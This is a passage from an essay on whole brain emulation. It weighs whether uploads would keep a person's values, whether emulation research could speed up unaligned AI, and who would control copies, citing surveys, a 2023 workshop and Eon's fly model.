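According to the Foresight Institute, he named connectivity as a significant challenge at the 2023 workshop and argued that most estimates overlook communication within the brain. He also expected the computing requirements to fall over the following five to ten years. Engineers have already run the fly model far faster on specialised chips, so speed is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome.

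Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, told the same workshop that to keep up with AI, emulation must also cost no more than AI that does the same work. Otherwise, employers have little reason to hire uploads, however fast they think.

### Would a copy keep the person's values?

A perfect copy of you would have your values, so in that sense it would be aligned with you by definition. But an imperfect copy may lose those values, which were the reason for making it, and the definition provides no way to judge whether a particular copy is good enough.

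Zeleznikow-Johnston's team asked neuroscientists to imagine a detailed map of one animal's perfectly preserved brain, together with recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The median respondent thought there was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. When the scenario included recordings from the same animal's cells, the median rose to 62%. The lower number is more relevant for people, because nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell.

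Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. When the survey asked how likely a preserved brain was to hold enough information to decode at least some memories, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths, which is encouraging for work based on wiring maps. But the survey was about memory, and a person's values presumably also depend on moods, drives and attachments, in which the brain's chemistry plays a large part. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left the preservation of personality out of their report.

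One participant in the dialogue was about 70% confident that the proteins in neurons' membranes would be a blocker to brain emulation, because they determine how a cell responds to its inputs and a scan would have to measure many kinds of them throughout the brain. The same participant was about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be a blocker.

Errors in an upload's values would be harder to notice than errors in its abilities. An upload that could not speak or do arithmetic would plainly be broken, but one that reasoned well and cared a little less about other people might pass every test its makers gave it. Researchers were considering this problem by 2012. *Whole brain emulation*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a paper from that year by Carl Shulman whose title is a question: could we use untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy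 ones?

One reply in the dialogue is that people know roughly how human minds work and what serious problems in them look like. Even a flawed emulation would probably fail in human ways, and researchers could check whether its responses had the same causes as a living brain's. This is an advantage over a language model that only imitates someone's writing. The advantage is limited, though, because human failings include cruelty and delusion, and checking the causes would require brain recordings that nobody can make in people.

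An early upload might also have trouble learning. The host had heard Dalrymple suggest that it might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload would be a poor alignment researcher however fast it ran, because it could not build on what it had worked out an hour earlier.

Adding the ability to learn would fix this, but then the upload's values could change as well. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would have to keep studying the original person to understand her current goals, and that its alignment with her would probably break down eventually. Running the upload faster would make this worse, because at ten times normal speed it lives through a decade for every year of hers. Karl Friston told Wright that he doubts anyone will ever fully simulate the human connectome, because experience is always reshaping its synapses. His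 doubt seems too pessimistic, but the constant reshaping is a good reason to expect a person and her copy to diverge.

In favour of uploading, the same essay suggests that it may be very hard to build anything smarter than a person and aligned with her without including something like an emulation of her. For example, an AI trained to work out what someone wants might end up with a model of her so detailed that it is much the same as an emulation. If so, AI companies may arrive at a kind of uploading by studying people's behaviour, without scanning a brain.

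### What the fly adds

Any upload that is to do research or take part in society needs a way to sense and act, so Eon's work joining a fly brain model to a body is useful experience. The simulation does not test whether values or memories survive copying, because nobody recorded what the mapped fly had learned and the behaviours in the video are instinctive. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues noted the same limit in the 2024 brain model, whose success at feeding they called "merely an observation of instinctual behavior".

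Small animals could provide a better test. The dialogue's host suggests uploading a worm and checking whether it remembers where it had learned to forage. Researchers could also train some flies to avoid a smell and others to approach it, then map and simulate each fly's brain. If people who didn't know how each fly had been trained could tell from its simulation's responses, that would be the first evidence that something an animal had learned can survive the process. Human values are much more complicated than a fly's dislike of a smell, but an approach that failed this test would be unlikely to preserve them.

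### Helping the wrong technology

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that research toward brain emulation could speed up AI before anyone can emulate a person. An emulation requires enormous detail about one brain, but an AI developer may need only a few general principles, such as how the brain learns so much from so few examples. The developer could use these to build a system of unfamiliar design with no human values, which would be more dangerous than an emulation.

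For Eon, this would be at least partly intentional. In his thread, Andregg lists three uses for emulation, including discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". He presents this as a benefit alongside uploading and does not discuss who else might use the algorithms.

Participants at the 2023 workshop disagreed about how serious the danger was. The dialogue's organisers suggested that short AI timelines may have made the worry moot. Events since then support them, because AI has advanced very quickly with little help from brain mapping. One more idea from neuroscience would probably make only a small difference now.

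But this defence weakens the proponents' own case. If advanced AI is a year or two away, emulation research has little time to do harm, but uploads will come too late to help. If AI is far enough away for uploads to arrive first, its developers will also have decades to borrow from neuroscience. Proponents could avoid this problem by keeping sensitive findings secret, and Thiergart raised confidentiality at the workshop. Secrecy would be difficult, though, in a field that depends on public maps and shared code, as Eon's fly did.

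### Who would control the copies?

Andregg objects to a future in which a few laboratories decide everything. Uploading could concentrate power in much the same way, because whoever owns the computers that run an upload can pause, copy or delete it. Andregg also lists "editable" among an upload's attractions, but if its owner can edit it, somebody else might too, including the moral intuitions that were supposed to make it safe. The workshop's participants worried about security breaches and the mistreatment of conscious emulations.

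Hanson forecasts what might happen even if nobody meant any harm. He expects most emulations to be copies of the most productive people, because employers would copy the best worker for each job many times. He expects these emulations to live without pain, hunger or disease, but to work long hours for subsistence wages. This fits poorly with Andregg's promise of participation, since most people would have few copies or none. Few could afford even one copy at the draft homepage's opening price of $7 million.

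An upload's values are also only as good as the original person's. In *A world of competing human emulations*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that large differences in power have always led to abuse and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. Another worries that some people's values are so at odds with everyone else's that even a perfect copy of such a person would be dangerous. A third replies that many people would work on a plan for uploading if it started to look practical. That may be right, but similar attention to AI has not yet produced an agreed plan for controlling it.

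Emulating only a small group of carefully chosen researchers, with rules about copying and outside supervision, would be much safer than an open market in emulations. But somebody would still have to choose the researchers and enforce the rules on people who think many times faster than their supervisors.

### Uploading after superintelligence

Wissner-Gross gives a different reason for building Eon. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest, he said he bets on what the world will look like after the AI transition, not on who wins during it, and described Eon as one of those bets. This avoids the problem of timing because, if the transition goes well, AI could do most of the neuroscience and people could upload themselves when the technology is ready.

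It also gives up the most important part of Andregg's case. Uploads that arrive after superintelligence cannot make it safe, and they would join a world already shaped by a few laboratories' systems. People might still want to upload themselves to live longer or keep up with AI, but they would need to be sure that the copy was them. One expert interviewed by the McGovern Institute warns that, without careful science, people could hurt themselves by handing over their health or agency to a digital model that is somebody else.
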